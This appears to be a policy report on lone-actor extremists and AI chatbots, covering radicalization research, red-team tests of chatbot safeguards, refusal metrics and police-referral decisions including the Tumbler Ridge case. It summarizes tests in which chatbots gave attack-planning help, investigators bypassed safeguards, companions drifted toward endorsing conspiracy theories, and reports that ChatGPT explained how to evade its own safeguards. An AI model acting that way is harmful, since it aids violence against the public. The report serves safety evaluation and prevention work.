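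Lone attackers are less isolated than the term suggests. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied 55 people in Europe and North America who had carried out attacks alone or were far along in preparing them. Of these, 62 percent had contact with people who were clearly radical, and 31 percent had at some point belonged to or taken part in a radical or terrorist group.

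These findings may be going out of date. In a study of 478 extremists in the United States that Herath and Whittaker describe, about a quarter used social media between 2005 and 2010, and the researchers judged it a primary cause of radicalization in 1 percent of cases. Between 2011 and 2016, 76 percent used it, and the researchers judged it a primary cause in 17 percent of cases. Many people in the Islamic State samples also tried to travel to Syria or plotted in groups, which gave them reasons to meet others. TCC fans have no such reason and may never meet in person.

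That fan still sees people at school and at home. For prevention, these offline contacts matter at least as much as whether he knows other extremists in person, because teachers, parents and friends may notice a change that no platform can detect.

### Whom attackers tell beforehand

Threat assessors use the term "leakage" for cases where a future attacker gives other people signs of the attack beforehand, deliberately or by accident. The term comes from a 2000 study of school violence. Researchers have since found leakage so often among lone terrorists that it is probably the best-documented opportunity to stop them, although estimates of its frequency vary widely.

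The lowest figure comes from *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016), produced by a project led by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It reports that 46 percent of 120 lone actors in Europe revealed extreme views or an intention to attack. Schuurman and colleagues found that 86 percent of the 55 people they studied had told others about their convictions. A third had spoken of committing an unspecified attack, and 26 percent had revealed specific plans, such as whom they intended to kill.

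A 2014 study of 119 lone actors by Gill and others reported much higher figures for intent. Family or friends knew of a specific intent to engage in terrorism in 64 percent of those cases, according to Rose and Morrison (2021) in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*. But 43 of Schuurman's 55 cases come from the same 119, so the gap between 26 and 64 percent probably has more to do with definitions than with the attackers. Schuurman and colleagues also chose the cases with the most information about planning, which may favour people who talked a lot. It seems safe to say that many lone attackers let someone see their views, and that a substantial minority, perhaps a majority, revealed that they intended to act.

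Researchers disagree about who hears attackers disclose their intentions beforehand, which is known as leakage. Ellis and Pantucci found that religiously inspired attackers leaked most often to friends and family (45 percent of their leakage, compared with 18 percent for the far right), while 41 percent of far-right leakage happened online. But the far-right percentages are based on fewer than 20 people. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2024) reports the opposite pattern, with 25 percent of jihadists who leaked doing so on social media, compared with 15 percent of right-wing extremists. Companies therefore shouldn't use ideology alone to decide where to look for leakage.

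What people reveal may be a better guide. Using court records on 31 Americans inspired by Islamic State, Rose and Morrison found that general support for the cause tended to appear publicly online, in writing. Intentions and details of an attack came out more often in speech, to people the attacker took for fellow supporters. Some of these people were undercover FBI agents, so the sample may exaggerate how readily attackers confide in sympathizers. Still, Gill also finds that speech was the most common form of leakage, at 69 percent, compared with 18 percent for social media. Friends heard it in 37 percent of cases and family in 15 percent.

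People who hear a warning often do not act on it. In Gill's data, 38 percent of cases with leakage led to no further action. Only 18 percent led to a report in time for the police to make an arrest and prevent the attack, and in about 10 percent the people who found out helped the would-be attacker. Ellis and Pantucci note that those closest to a potential extremist are often reluctant to intervene. This suggests that making it easier and less frightening to report a friend could achieve more than another detection tool.

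Leakage has a serious weakness as a warning sign. Most of these studies include only people who attacked or were about to, so they can't show how many others say the same things but never attack. Rose and Morrison mention a study that compared school shooters with other students who had caused concern. Five warning behaviours were significantly more common among the shooters, including signs of preparation and identification with earlier attackers, but leakage wasn't one of them. This may be partly because students often cause concern by saying something alarming. Still, the result suggests that an alarming remark is a reason to find out more about someone but a poor reason to assume they will attack, since attackers are so rare.

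Some attackers also say little about their plans, so any system that depends on leakage will tend to catch the careless ones. Only 26 percent of the people Schuurman and colleagues studied took any steps to keep their plans secret, but that group includes Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011.

### Violent extremists tend to post less

Research on Stormfront, one of the oldest and largest white supremacist forums, suggests that the people who talk about violence online are generally not the ones who commit it. If platforms prioritized accounts by how much they post or how extreme they sound, they would probably find mostly the wrong people.

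Scrivens and several colleagues have spent years comparing forum users who were violent offline with non-violent users who held similar views. *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) summarizes this work and reports that the violent users posted much less. Non-violent users stayed active longer and wrote more ideological posts and more posts urging others to violence. Scrivens and Chermak suggest that non-violent users see themselves as ideologues, while violent users worry about the police and keep a low profile. Interviews with former violent extremists support the explanation for violent users.

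A post quoted by Ellis and Pantucci shows the problem with judging posts by their tone. One attacker wrote on a far-right forum, "Watch TV on Sunday, I will be the star", followed by neo-Nazi slogans. A filter for extremist language would have flagged the slogans, which were ordinary there, but the useful information was the day of the week.

Scrivens and Chermak advise analysts to worry less about people who post constantly and more about those who rarely post. Worrying less about constant posters is sound if the aim is to find attackers. But it is hard to focus on people who rarely post, because most online communities have a great many of them and nearly all are harmless, so posting rarely can't be a criterion for reporting someone.

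Changes in an account's behaviour may be more useful. One subgroup of violent users posted little, then became more active and called for violence shortly before they went quiet. Violent users also posted a larger share of their calls to violence on the forum's busiest days. But the samples are small, with 99 users in one of the main studies, and the researchers don't know exactly when each user committed violence. Some may have been violent before they wrote their first post, in which case the burst of activity would not have predicted their violence. We also don't know whether the pattern holds for teenagers on TikTok or Discord, who may want attention more than they fear the police.

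Removing the loudest accounts still has some value because they spread propaganda that less prolific users may draw on. But a platform should count these removals as reducing propaganda and not assume that it has found its most dangerous users.

### Whether chatbots replace the friend who would have heard

The leakage studies cover a period when someone with a violent plan could only confide in other people. Schuurman's cases end in 2015 and Rose and Morrison's in January 2019, so the studies can't show whether people who talk to a chatbot tell their friends less.

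Schuurman and colleagues note that lone attackers often seek approval from people they see as authorities and ask others for practical help, sometimes without revealing what it is for. An agreeable chatbot can provide some of that approval and help. If Jaswant Singh Chail had told a person about his plan to kill the Queen, instead of his chatbot girlfriend, that person might have called the police.

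Other leakage comes from a desire for fame, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for an audience. The Pirkkala attacker wrote his manifesto with ChatGPT's help but allegedly sent it to several WhatsApp groups. People will probably keep boasting to others even if they take their quiet requests for help and approval to chatbots. This is a guess based on motives and two cases, neither of which shows what the person would have done without a chatbot.

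A company that hosts a chatbot can store the exact words of a conversation, whereas a friend remembers one imperfectly and may deny it took place. It is much less certain how often the company could have recognized an attacker from such chats beforehand, because there is little evidence. A friend knows whether the person has a dark sense of humour, has just been expelled or keeps a knife under the bed, while the company sees only text, which possibly nobody reads until after the attack.

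To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare attackers who confided in chatbots with similar attackers who didn't, and count how many in each group also told a person. They would also need chats from people who talked about violence and never attacked, and AI companies hold most of those.

### The sequence from grievance to attack

Schuurman and colleagues reconstructed when each kind of behaviour began. On average, contact with a radical milieu came first, followed by talk of extreme convictions and then talk of violence. Most practical preparation started only after that. The whole process usually took months or years. The dates are often rough, and individuals skip steps or go back, so the sequence can suggest where people might intervene but can't predict what someone will do next. The table adds an earlier stage, before any contact with extremists, and the aftermath.

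| Step | Who can notice | Levers that could reach the person |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance, or fascination with violence | Family, friends, teachers, sometimes the host of a chatbot | Referral to support, counter-messaging |
| Contact with extremist material and sympathizers | Platforms, other users | Removal of accounts and communities, counter-messaging |
| Talk of extreme convictions | Friends, family, other users, platforms | Referral to support, removal of posts that break the rules |
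| Talk of an attack | Whoever hears it, including the host of a chatbot | Report to the police |
| Preparation | People at home, sellers, hosts of AI models, police | Safeguards in AI models, limits on distribution, terrorism law |
| Attack and aftermath | Police, platforms, the attacker's audience | Removal of footage and manifestos, to deter imitators |

The top of the table covers a huge number of people, almost none of whom will ever hurt anyone, so only measures that do little harm to the innocent make sense there. Further down, there are far fewer people and stronger evidence, but less time to intervene. AI safeguards are most likely to matter during preparation, when someone asks for practical help, although the person may also confide in a chatbot much earlier. Developers can test how a chatbot responds to an angry user at that earlier stage.

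Preparation is easier to notice than one might think. Most of the people Schuurman studied kept their weapons or materials at home, and only 11 percent found a remote place to work. Parents and flatmates therefore have a chance to see preparations that an AI company can't, especially if the person runs a model offline with its safeguards removed.

The police may also already know something about the person. Almost half of the 55 had contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over offences unrelated to extremism, and 27 percent were under suspicion of terrorism at the time. An ambiguous chat that looks like a bad joke to an AI company may look more serious to an officer who knows that its author has a conviction for assault.

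## Testing and strengthening safeguards in AI models

Safeguards in AI models are suited to preventing misuse by self-directed users because they respond to the request, so nobody has to work out which group, if any, the user belongs to. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions works the same way on an Islamic State supporter, a fan of school shootings and a man with a grudge against his former employer. It also works immediately, before anyone has read the conversation.

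The drawback of these safeguards is that someone refused by one chatbot can try another. Protection therefore depends on the weakest popular chatbot as well as the best, and recent tests found very large differences between them.

### The layers around a hosted model

The innermost safeguard is trained refusal. A language model that has only learned to continue text would continue a bomb recipe as readily as a cake recipe, so developers train it further on examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across the model's parameters, and nobody can inspect it as they would a written rule. Because this tendency depends on wording, the model refuses requests that resemble its training examples more reliably than unusual ones.

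The company can place classifiers around the model. These are separate, usually smaller models that only evaluate text. An input classifier estimates how likely the user's message is to break the rules. An output classifier checks the answer while the main model is writing it and can cut it off, which helps when an innocent-looking question draws a dangerous reply. The company chooses the score at which a classifier intervenes. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework.

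Neither check helps much when every message is harmless by itself. A question about a building's opening hours seems ordinary unless one knows that the same user talked about revenge an hour earlier. A model can consider earlier messages in a conversation, and some services also remember previous conversations or monitor an account's history. A user can get around these measures by opening a new account or moving to another company's chatbot.

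Age-based limits apply stricter rules to minors, whom a service can identify by asking for a date of birth, estimating age from the way someone writes, or demanding proof of age. These limits matter for the TCC's many young fans, but they depend on how reliable the age check is. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for ISD by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), describes how the companion chatbot Replika sometimes reacted to harmful prompts by asking users to verify their age, which they did by picking one of the answers on offer.

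Companies combine these layers because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If trained refusal and a classifier each missed 20 percent of harmful requests, and their failures were independent, only 4 percent would get past both. But wording that misleads the model may well mislead the classifier too, which would make the true figure higher.

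Only trained refusal travels with an open-weight model when someone downloads it, and users can remove even that.

### What a single question gets

Tech Against Terrorism published its benchmark, a standard set of test questions, in July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes its design. Testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed), or about 92 per model. Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get around a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organization had listed.

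To measure uplift, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person might have found in a similar amount of time. They counted a response as uplift only if it helped more than the search results did. About a third of all responses met this standard. Since 57 percent were full refusals, roughly three in four of the remaining responses gave uplift.

The testers also made requests with the same technical content but different stated purposes. The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user openly wanted to cause harm and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher.

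These averages weight all models equally, so a small model with few users counts as much as ChatGPT. The sample also included two models stripped of their safeguards, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The other 25 models refused about 61 percent of requests, assuming every model received the same number.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because real users ask again after a refusal. That is a reasonable claim about what a persistent person could extract, but the figures may not understate the danger from ordinary chatbots. Most of the models sampled were open-weight, and such models can run without the classifiers and account checks that consumer services use.

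### What a teenager gets after hinting at violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested whether chatbots connect a request with what the user said earlier. In November and December 2025 they used accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and the European Union, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They wrote 18 scenarios involving different kinds of attack, each with two opening messages that hinted at the user's state of mind, followed by two practical requests. They ran every scenario twice on each of ten chatbots, which produced 720 responses to the requests.

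ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76 percent of its responses and often added a crisis helpline number. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reproduces one refusal in which Claude reviewed the user's earlier questions and gave their pattern as its reason.

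Much of what the testers asked for was ordinary information, such as the layout of a school campus. Perplexity's 100 percent suggests that a chatbot can answer a practical question correctly while ignoring the two messages that made it alarming. It is not evidence that Perplexity would explain how to build a bomb, but ignoring those messages may be the more relevant failure when the user has a knife or a legally bought gun.

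The result also shows that the stated age of these accounts had little effect in late 2025. This may have partly changed. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models.

### What a patient attacker gets

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Every platform refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four and obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours.

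GAO then had the plans checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged them workable. The information wasn't new, but in GAO's view the platforms put together in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

One company later reviewed the more than 300 prompts GAO had sent it. By its count, a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful, GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer, according to FedScoop. None of these categories covers dangerous answers, yet GAO got its plan. Either the company misjudged some answers, or the investigators assembled a dangerous plan from answers that each looked acceptable. In the second case, a classifier that reads one answer at a time would not have detected the plan.

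Companies could also use the same count to detect misuse. A user who gets about a hundred refusals while asking about one kind of attack leaves an obvious pattern in the account's history, even if each answer looks harmless, and few chemistry students would do that. The company would then have to decide separately what to do with the account and whether to tell the police.

GAO's testers were professionals with time and a clear goal. A frightened or impulsive 15-year-old might give up after a few refusals, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. The test shows that determined people could get past the safeguards in place in spring 2026, but not how many less determined people those safeguards stopped.

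### What happens in a long conversation about a grievance

Dukić and colleagues tested chatbots on hateful beliefs rather than attack planning. The ten systems were six general-purpose chatbots, three companions (chatbots that simulate a friend or partner) and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social media platform popular with the far right. Two analysts each held ten-prompt conversations with every system on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each topic, they played a curious user, a convinced user and a user who wanted to act. This produced 180 conversations and about 1,800 responses.

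The two analysts each scored every response from 1 (rejected the harmful idea) to 5 (endorsed or facilitated harm), then tried to settle their differences in scoring.

The nine mainstream systems averaged 1.6 at the first prompt and 2.1 at the tenth. A score of 2 means low risk, so the average chatbot became a little less firm but stayed close to low risk. The changes varied widely between systems. Claude's score didn't change and Grok's rose by 0.1, while those of the companion chatbots Replika and Nomi rose by 0.8 and 1.5. In some conversations, Nomi rejected extremist claims at first but had adopted them by the tenth prompt.

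Dukić and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Early objections may carry less weight as the conversation gets longer, or training may have taught the models to agree with the user. If agreement is the cause, stricter filters won't solve the problem, because a company whose companion keeps customers by agreeing with them has a commercial reason not to change it.

A sensible safeguard would become stricter as the user moved closer to action, but the scores hardly changed, from 1.8 with the curious user to 1.6 with the convinced one and 1.7 with the one who wanted to act. Companions scored worse than general-purpose chatbots at every stage, averaging 2.0 overall against 1.5. Three companions are too few to say much about companions in general, and the analysts had set these three up to be "judgement-free", edgy and loyal, which probably made them more likely to agree with users.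 Many real users choose similar settings, though.

None of the systems encouraged violence, and nearly all responses argued against it when it came up. The usual failure was confirming a conspiracy theory. No one knows whether hearing a chatbot confirm such a theory makes anyone more violent.

### Why the rankings and verdicts differ

Some chatbots look safe in one test and dangerous in another. The CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" and counted seven cases in which it encouraged violence, but Dukić and colleagues gave it a score of 1.6, the best among companion chatbots and better than Gemini's. Grok had the second-best score in their study, at 1.3, but in GAO's test it and the other three platforms all produced a workable attack plan.

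| Test | User the testers imitated | Length of the exchange | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | Someone with one question | One message | Help beyond a web search |
| CCDH and CNN | A 13-year-old who has hinted at violence | Four messages | Practical help |
| GAO | A patient attacker | Up to 12 hours | A plan that experts judged workable |
| Dukić and colleagues | Someone drawn to extremist beliefs | Ten prompts | Support for harmful beliefs |

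A chatbot may be able to argue with a conspiracy theory but not decline a practical request, or the reverse. Test results also depend on the chatbot's settings, especially for companions, whose users design the character. Companies replace their models every few months, so a ranking from late 2025 may describe products that no longer exist.

The verdicts differ even more than the rankings because GAO asked whether testers could get an attack plan at all, while the other testers measured how often chatbots fail. A model that gives one dangerous answer in 300 prompts fails GAO's test but scores 99.7 percent on a benchmark, and both results can be correct. A government worried about a trained and persistent attacker should give more weight to GAO's test, while a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils learns more from the CCDH's.

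GAO's results don't support a ranking of the four platforms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models for other reasons.

Claude came first or joint first in the other three tests. Agreement between such different tests is better evidence than any one ranking, but it only shows how Claude compares with other models, and investigators still got past Claude's safeguards.

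How a developer trained a model seems to matter more than whether it published the parameters, at least until somebody alters them. In Tech Against Terrorism's ranking, Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, shared the top position with Claude, and China's MiniMax came close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked just above the models that had been stripped of their safeguards.

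### Why a refusal rate is not a safety rating

Tech Against Terrorism warns against judging a model by how often it refuses, and a small example shows why. Suppose testers grade every failure from 1, for a trivial hint, to 5, for a complete and correct plan. Model A fails on 10 percent of harmful requests, always at severity 5. Model B fails on 30 percent, always at severity 1. Going by refusals, A looks much safer, with 90 percent against 70. Multiplying each failure rate by its severity reverses the order:

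- Model A: 0.10 × 5 = 0.5
- Model B: 0.30 × 1 = 0.3

However, nobody has established that a severity-5 answer on such a scale does exactly five times the harm of a severity-1 answer. Model B fails three times as often as Model A, so A is more dangerous if its failures are more than three times as harmful as B's. With weapons, the true ratio of harm is probably far higher. If a complete plan is a hundred times worse than a hint, A scores 10 and B still scores 0.3.

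Averages can hide the same problem even when testers grade severity. In the study by Dukić and colleagues, Replika and Nomi both averaged 2.2, but Nomi gave 22 responses that scored 4 or more and Replika gave only six. Testers should therefore publish the number of failures in each grade, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Refusals are also easy to miscount. In 15 percent of the benchmark's responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but then supplied the content. A careless grader, or an automatic one that looks only at the opening words, would count these as refusals and report a refusal rate of 72 percent instead of 57 percent.

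A severity score also needs a correction for competence, because some models agree to help but get the answer wrong. Hadley wants testers to measure willingness and uplift separately, since the two failures need different remedies. A willing but incompetent model is still a concern because its successor may be just as willing and know far more.

### Which weapons and tasks need stricter safeguards

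The models in the benchmark refused about 80 percent of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. They also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that developers designed safeguards for the questions they expected.

Developers shouldn't necessarily raise all these figures to 80 percent. Refusing questions about knives would inconvenience cooks and prevent very little harm. The gap for improvised chemical weapons is much more serious because instructions matter more there. Advice on getting a gun falls in between, since buying one is lawful in many places, but ways around the legal checks could matter a great deal to a teenager who can't pass them.

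This suggests two rules. If the information itself is dangerous, a model should withhold it from everyone, whatever they say about themselves. If the information is ordinary, the topic is a poor guide to whether the model should refuse, and the safeguard has to rely on context, as in the CCDH's test. A company could raise its score for knives by having its model refuse more questions about them, without making the model any better at recognizing a user who had just described whom he wanted to hurt.

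Tests will also have to get longer. Ten prompts is short compared with the conversations of a lonely teenager who talks to an AI companion every night, and single questions miss the problem altogether. Hadley argues that a model that withholds instructions may still help in small ways that add up, by correcting a mistake, weakening a doubt or treating the project as serious. People can't hold thousands of long conversations with every new release. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the non-profit is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation, in which AI simulates users at risk of radicalization. Simulated users make tests easy to repeat, but somebody will need to check whether they talk like real teenagers.

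The most useful comparison for a company is between its own model before and after an update. If the updated model refuses fewer high-severity questions, or if risk rises more steeply over a long conversation, the company can act on that warning before release. After release, it can review a sample of the answers its classifiers let through, because reviewing only what they blocked would reveal mistaken refusals but not the harmful answers that the classifiers missed.

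### The cost to researchers, journalists and novelists

Every prompt in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark was harmful, so a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score. None of the four tests measured how often chatbots refuse people with good reasons to ask, such as researchers studying propaganda, journalists trying to understand how an attack happened, novelists writing about one, content moderators and worried parents.

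Mistaken refusals also create safety risks. A parent who has found something strange in a son's bedroom needs a clear answer about whether to be alarmed. People who get too many pointless refusals may move to services with weaker safeguards, where nobody will notice if one of these users is dangerous.

Hadley sees the jump from 17 to 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher as a structural weakness, because anyone can make that claim. But a model that ignored the stated purpose completely would have to treat historians and attackers the same way. The stated purpose is useful when the question is about ideology, history or prevention, but it should carry no weight when the answer would be a set of working instructions, since a historian seldom needs those and a novelist needs only a convincing scene.

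Companies could instead verify researchers and give them wider access. This would work well for universities and large newspapers but badly for freelancers and first-time novelists. Companies would also have to protect the verified accounts against theft.

Testers could measure how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and reporting the results for both. A change that blocks many more attackers and only a few more legitimate users, such as students, is probably worth making. Without the harmless requests, a company can't tell whether a model has become better at recognizing misuse or is just refusing more requests overall.

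OpenAI accepted more of this downside in October 2026, when it limited how its models discuss past mass attacks. Such limits affect people, including TCC fans, well before they prepare anything. The facts about famous attacks are easy to find online, so withholding them can't achieve much. The better argument for the limits is that a chatbot will talk about a killer for as long as a fan likes and help with fan fiction, whereas a person might get bored or worried.

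It is too early to say whether the limits help. A fan whom ChatGPT refuses may lose interest, or may go back to a forum where others will talk. Survivors, teachers and people who design prevention programmes also need to discuss these attacks, so the limits would do the least damage if they restricted admiration, role play and tactical detail but allowed ordinary historical discussion.

### What the law requires of chatbots

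Most of these choices remain with the companies. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary reviews of AI models before release and for a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The government's agreements with the major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A plot with a rifle or a homemade bomb fits none of these categories well, although it is much closer to what self-directed attackers do. Hadley found no plan to test systematically how models respond to someone who wants to commit a terrorist attack.

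Britain has a broader law, the Online Safety Act of 2023, but Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see each other's posts. A chatbot that talks to one user in private may be neither. Standalone chatbots were in many cases still outside the law in 2026, when Dukić and colleagues published their study urging the government to close the gap.

Bringing chatbots under the Act would not be enough. Social media rules mostly apply to individual posts that are illegal or harmful, but a conversation in which a chatbot repeatedly agrees with a grievance may not contain a single sentence that breaks a rule. Dukić and colleagues want regulators to consider whole conversations, and to impose stricter duties on any system that builds an emotional bond or remembers its users, whether or not the company markets it as a companion. The second proposal is sensible because general-purpose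 chatbots are acquiring the same features.

A duty to test long conversations and publish the results by severity would be fairly easy to enforce and would help buyers and parents compare products. It would do little about a developer who doesn't want safeguards in the first place. Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 scored 4 or more, and Arya often added conspiracy theories that the analysts hadn't mentioned. Yet it also argued strongly against violence and recommended legal means. A law against helping attackers would hardly apply to it, and a law that did would have to restrict the expression of political opinions.

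## Deciding when to report a user to the police

When a chatbot refuses to help with an attack, the person who asked can still try elsewhere. The company may then know something that no parent, teacher or police officer knows, and it has to decide whether to tell anyone. A police referral is a report that a company makes to the authorities on its own initiative, unlike a response to a subpoena, where the police already have a suspect and want records.

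### From automated flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, scan what users write and flag possible violations. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.

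OpenAI closes a user's account for a serious violation. It also tries to ban the user's other accounts and prevent new ones, and the user can appeal. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff apply structured criteria and may consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

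OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer them to the police. Breaking the rules is enough for a ban, but a referral requires staff to predict what the user will do, which is much harder. OpenAI does not tell the police about most of its bans for violence.

A company can miss warning signs well before it reaches that prediction. It may not be looking for them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for signs of psychological distress. Reviewers may also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

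OpenAI's published procedure ends when the company contacts the police. It has no step for finding out what the police did or whether the user was dangerous. Without that information, a company can't learn which of its referrals were right.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the teenager, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the case by the Korean lawyer Jeong (정, 2026).

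OpenAI admits that it banned her and decided not to call the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also admits she got around the ban by opening a second account. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Jeong points out that an apology is not an admission of legal liability.

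OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for telling the police. The closest public description of that threshold came later in 2025, when Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported that reviewers could go to the police if they judged a user to be an imminent threat to others.

How OpenAI reached its decision is in dispute. According to Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, the Wall Street Journal reported that several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities and that the leaders chose not to. The victims' families make much the same claim in court. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. No court has yet established who decided, how specific the chats were, or whether alerting the authorities would have prevented the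 shooting.

The magazine Mother Jones, in an article based partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made on a 3D printer and advised her on improving it. The magazine had earlier reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its own safeguards. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI's safeguards failed in addition to its referral procedure.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted all the logs sealed. The judge wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".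 Readers of the logs will know that she went on to carry out the shooting, which OpenAI's reviewers did not know. A fair test of the reviewers' judgement would therefore mix her chats with those of users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

### The revised criteria of April 2026

OpenAI published its current criteria in a post on 28 April 2026, the day before lawsuits by seven families became public. Harrison Dupré notes that reporters were already asking the company about the lawsuits and that the post never mentions Tumbler Ridge.

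The most important feature of the criteria is their flexibility. OpenAI can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not stated the target, means and timing of an attack. This makes sense, because few people will tell a chatbot all three.

The word "imminent" is the weak point in the new criteria. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer applying the criteria to the June 2025 chats could still have concluded that no attack was imminent. Schuurman and colleagues found that moving from extreme talk to an attack usually takes months or years.

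Waiting for clearer signs can also leave too little time. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had talked to ChatGPT about mass violence. His last prompt before the shooting was a practical question about his gun. The danger was imminent by then, but no reviewer could have read the message and reached the police in time. A useful report would have had to rely on his earlier, vaguer chats.

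Imminence is a better guide to how quickly a company should report a user than to whether it should. An attack planned for tomorrow warrants an emergency call, while a credible plan with no date could go to a police threat-assessment unit within a few days.

### Why most reports could be wrong

The base rate is the share of all users who are in fact planning violence. When it is very low, even an accurate system reports mostly harmless people, simply because there are so many of them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The other numbers in this example are assumptions, since nobody has published the real ones:

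- One user in 10 million is planning violence, which makes 120 people.
- An automated filter flags 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.
- Human reviewers, whose errors are independent of the filter's, pass on 95 percent of the true flags and 0.1 percent of the false ones.

The filter flags about 119 of the 120 planners (0.99 × 120) and about 1.2 million harmless people (0.001 × 1.2 billion). After review, about 113 planners remain (0.95 × 119), along with 1,200 harmless people (0.001 × 1.2 million). The company would report 1,313 people to the police, of whom about 9 percent would be planners (113 ÷ 1,313).

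The next table changes the assumptions, one row at a time.

| Changed assumption | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 1,200 | 9% |
| One user in 1 million is planning violence | 1,129 | 1,200 | 48% |
| One user in 100 million is planning violence | 11 | 1,200 | 1% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 113 | 120 | 48% |
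| The filter catches only half of the planners | 57 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Reviewers pass on 1% of false flags | 113 | 12,000 | 1% |
| Stricter reviewers pass on 70% of true flags and 0.01% of false ones | 83 | 120 | 41% |

Cutting false flags tenfold raises the share of correct reports from 9 to 48 percent. Catching every planner, with as many false flags as before, would hardly change that share, since the filter already catches 99 percent of them. But a company that looks only at the share of correct reports will overlook the planners it misses. The stricter reviewers in the last row make correct reports far more often than those in the first, but they leave 37 planners unreported instead of seven.

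The example optimistically assumes that reviewers reject 999 out of 1,000 false flags, even though these harmless conversations resemble dangerous ones closely enough to trigger the filter. They include violent fiction, dark jokes and TCC fans' long discussions of killers. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 1.2 million flags takes 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 people. A company with a small team will have to make its filter less sensitive, and then nobody will read some of the planners' chats. The calculation also covers only one pass through the user base. If the filter flags different harmless people every week, the mistaken reports accumulate.

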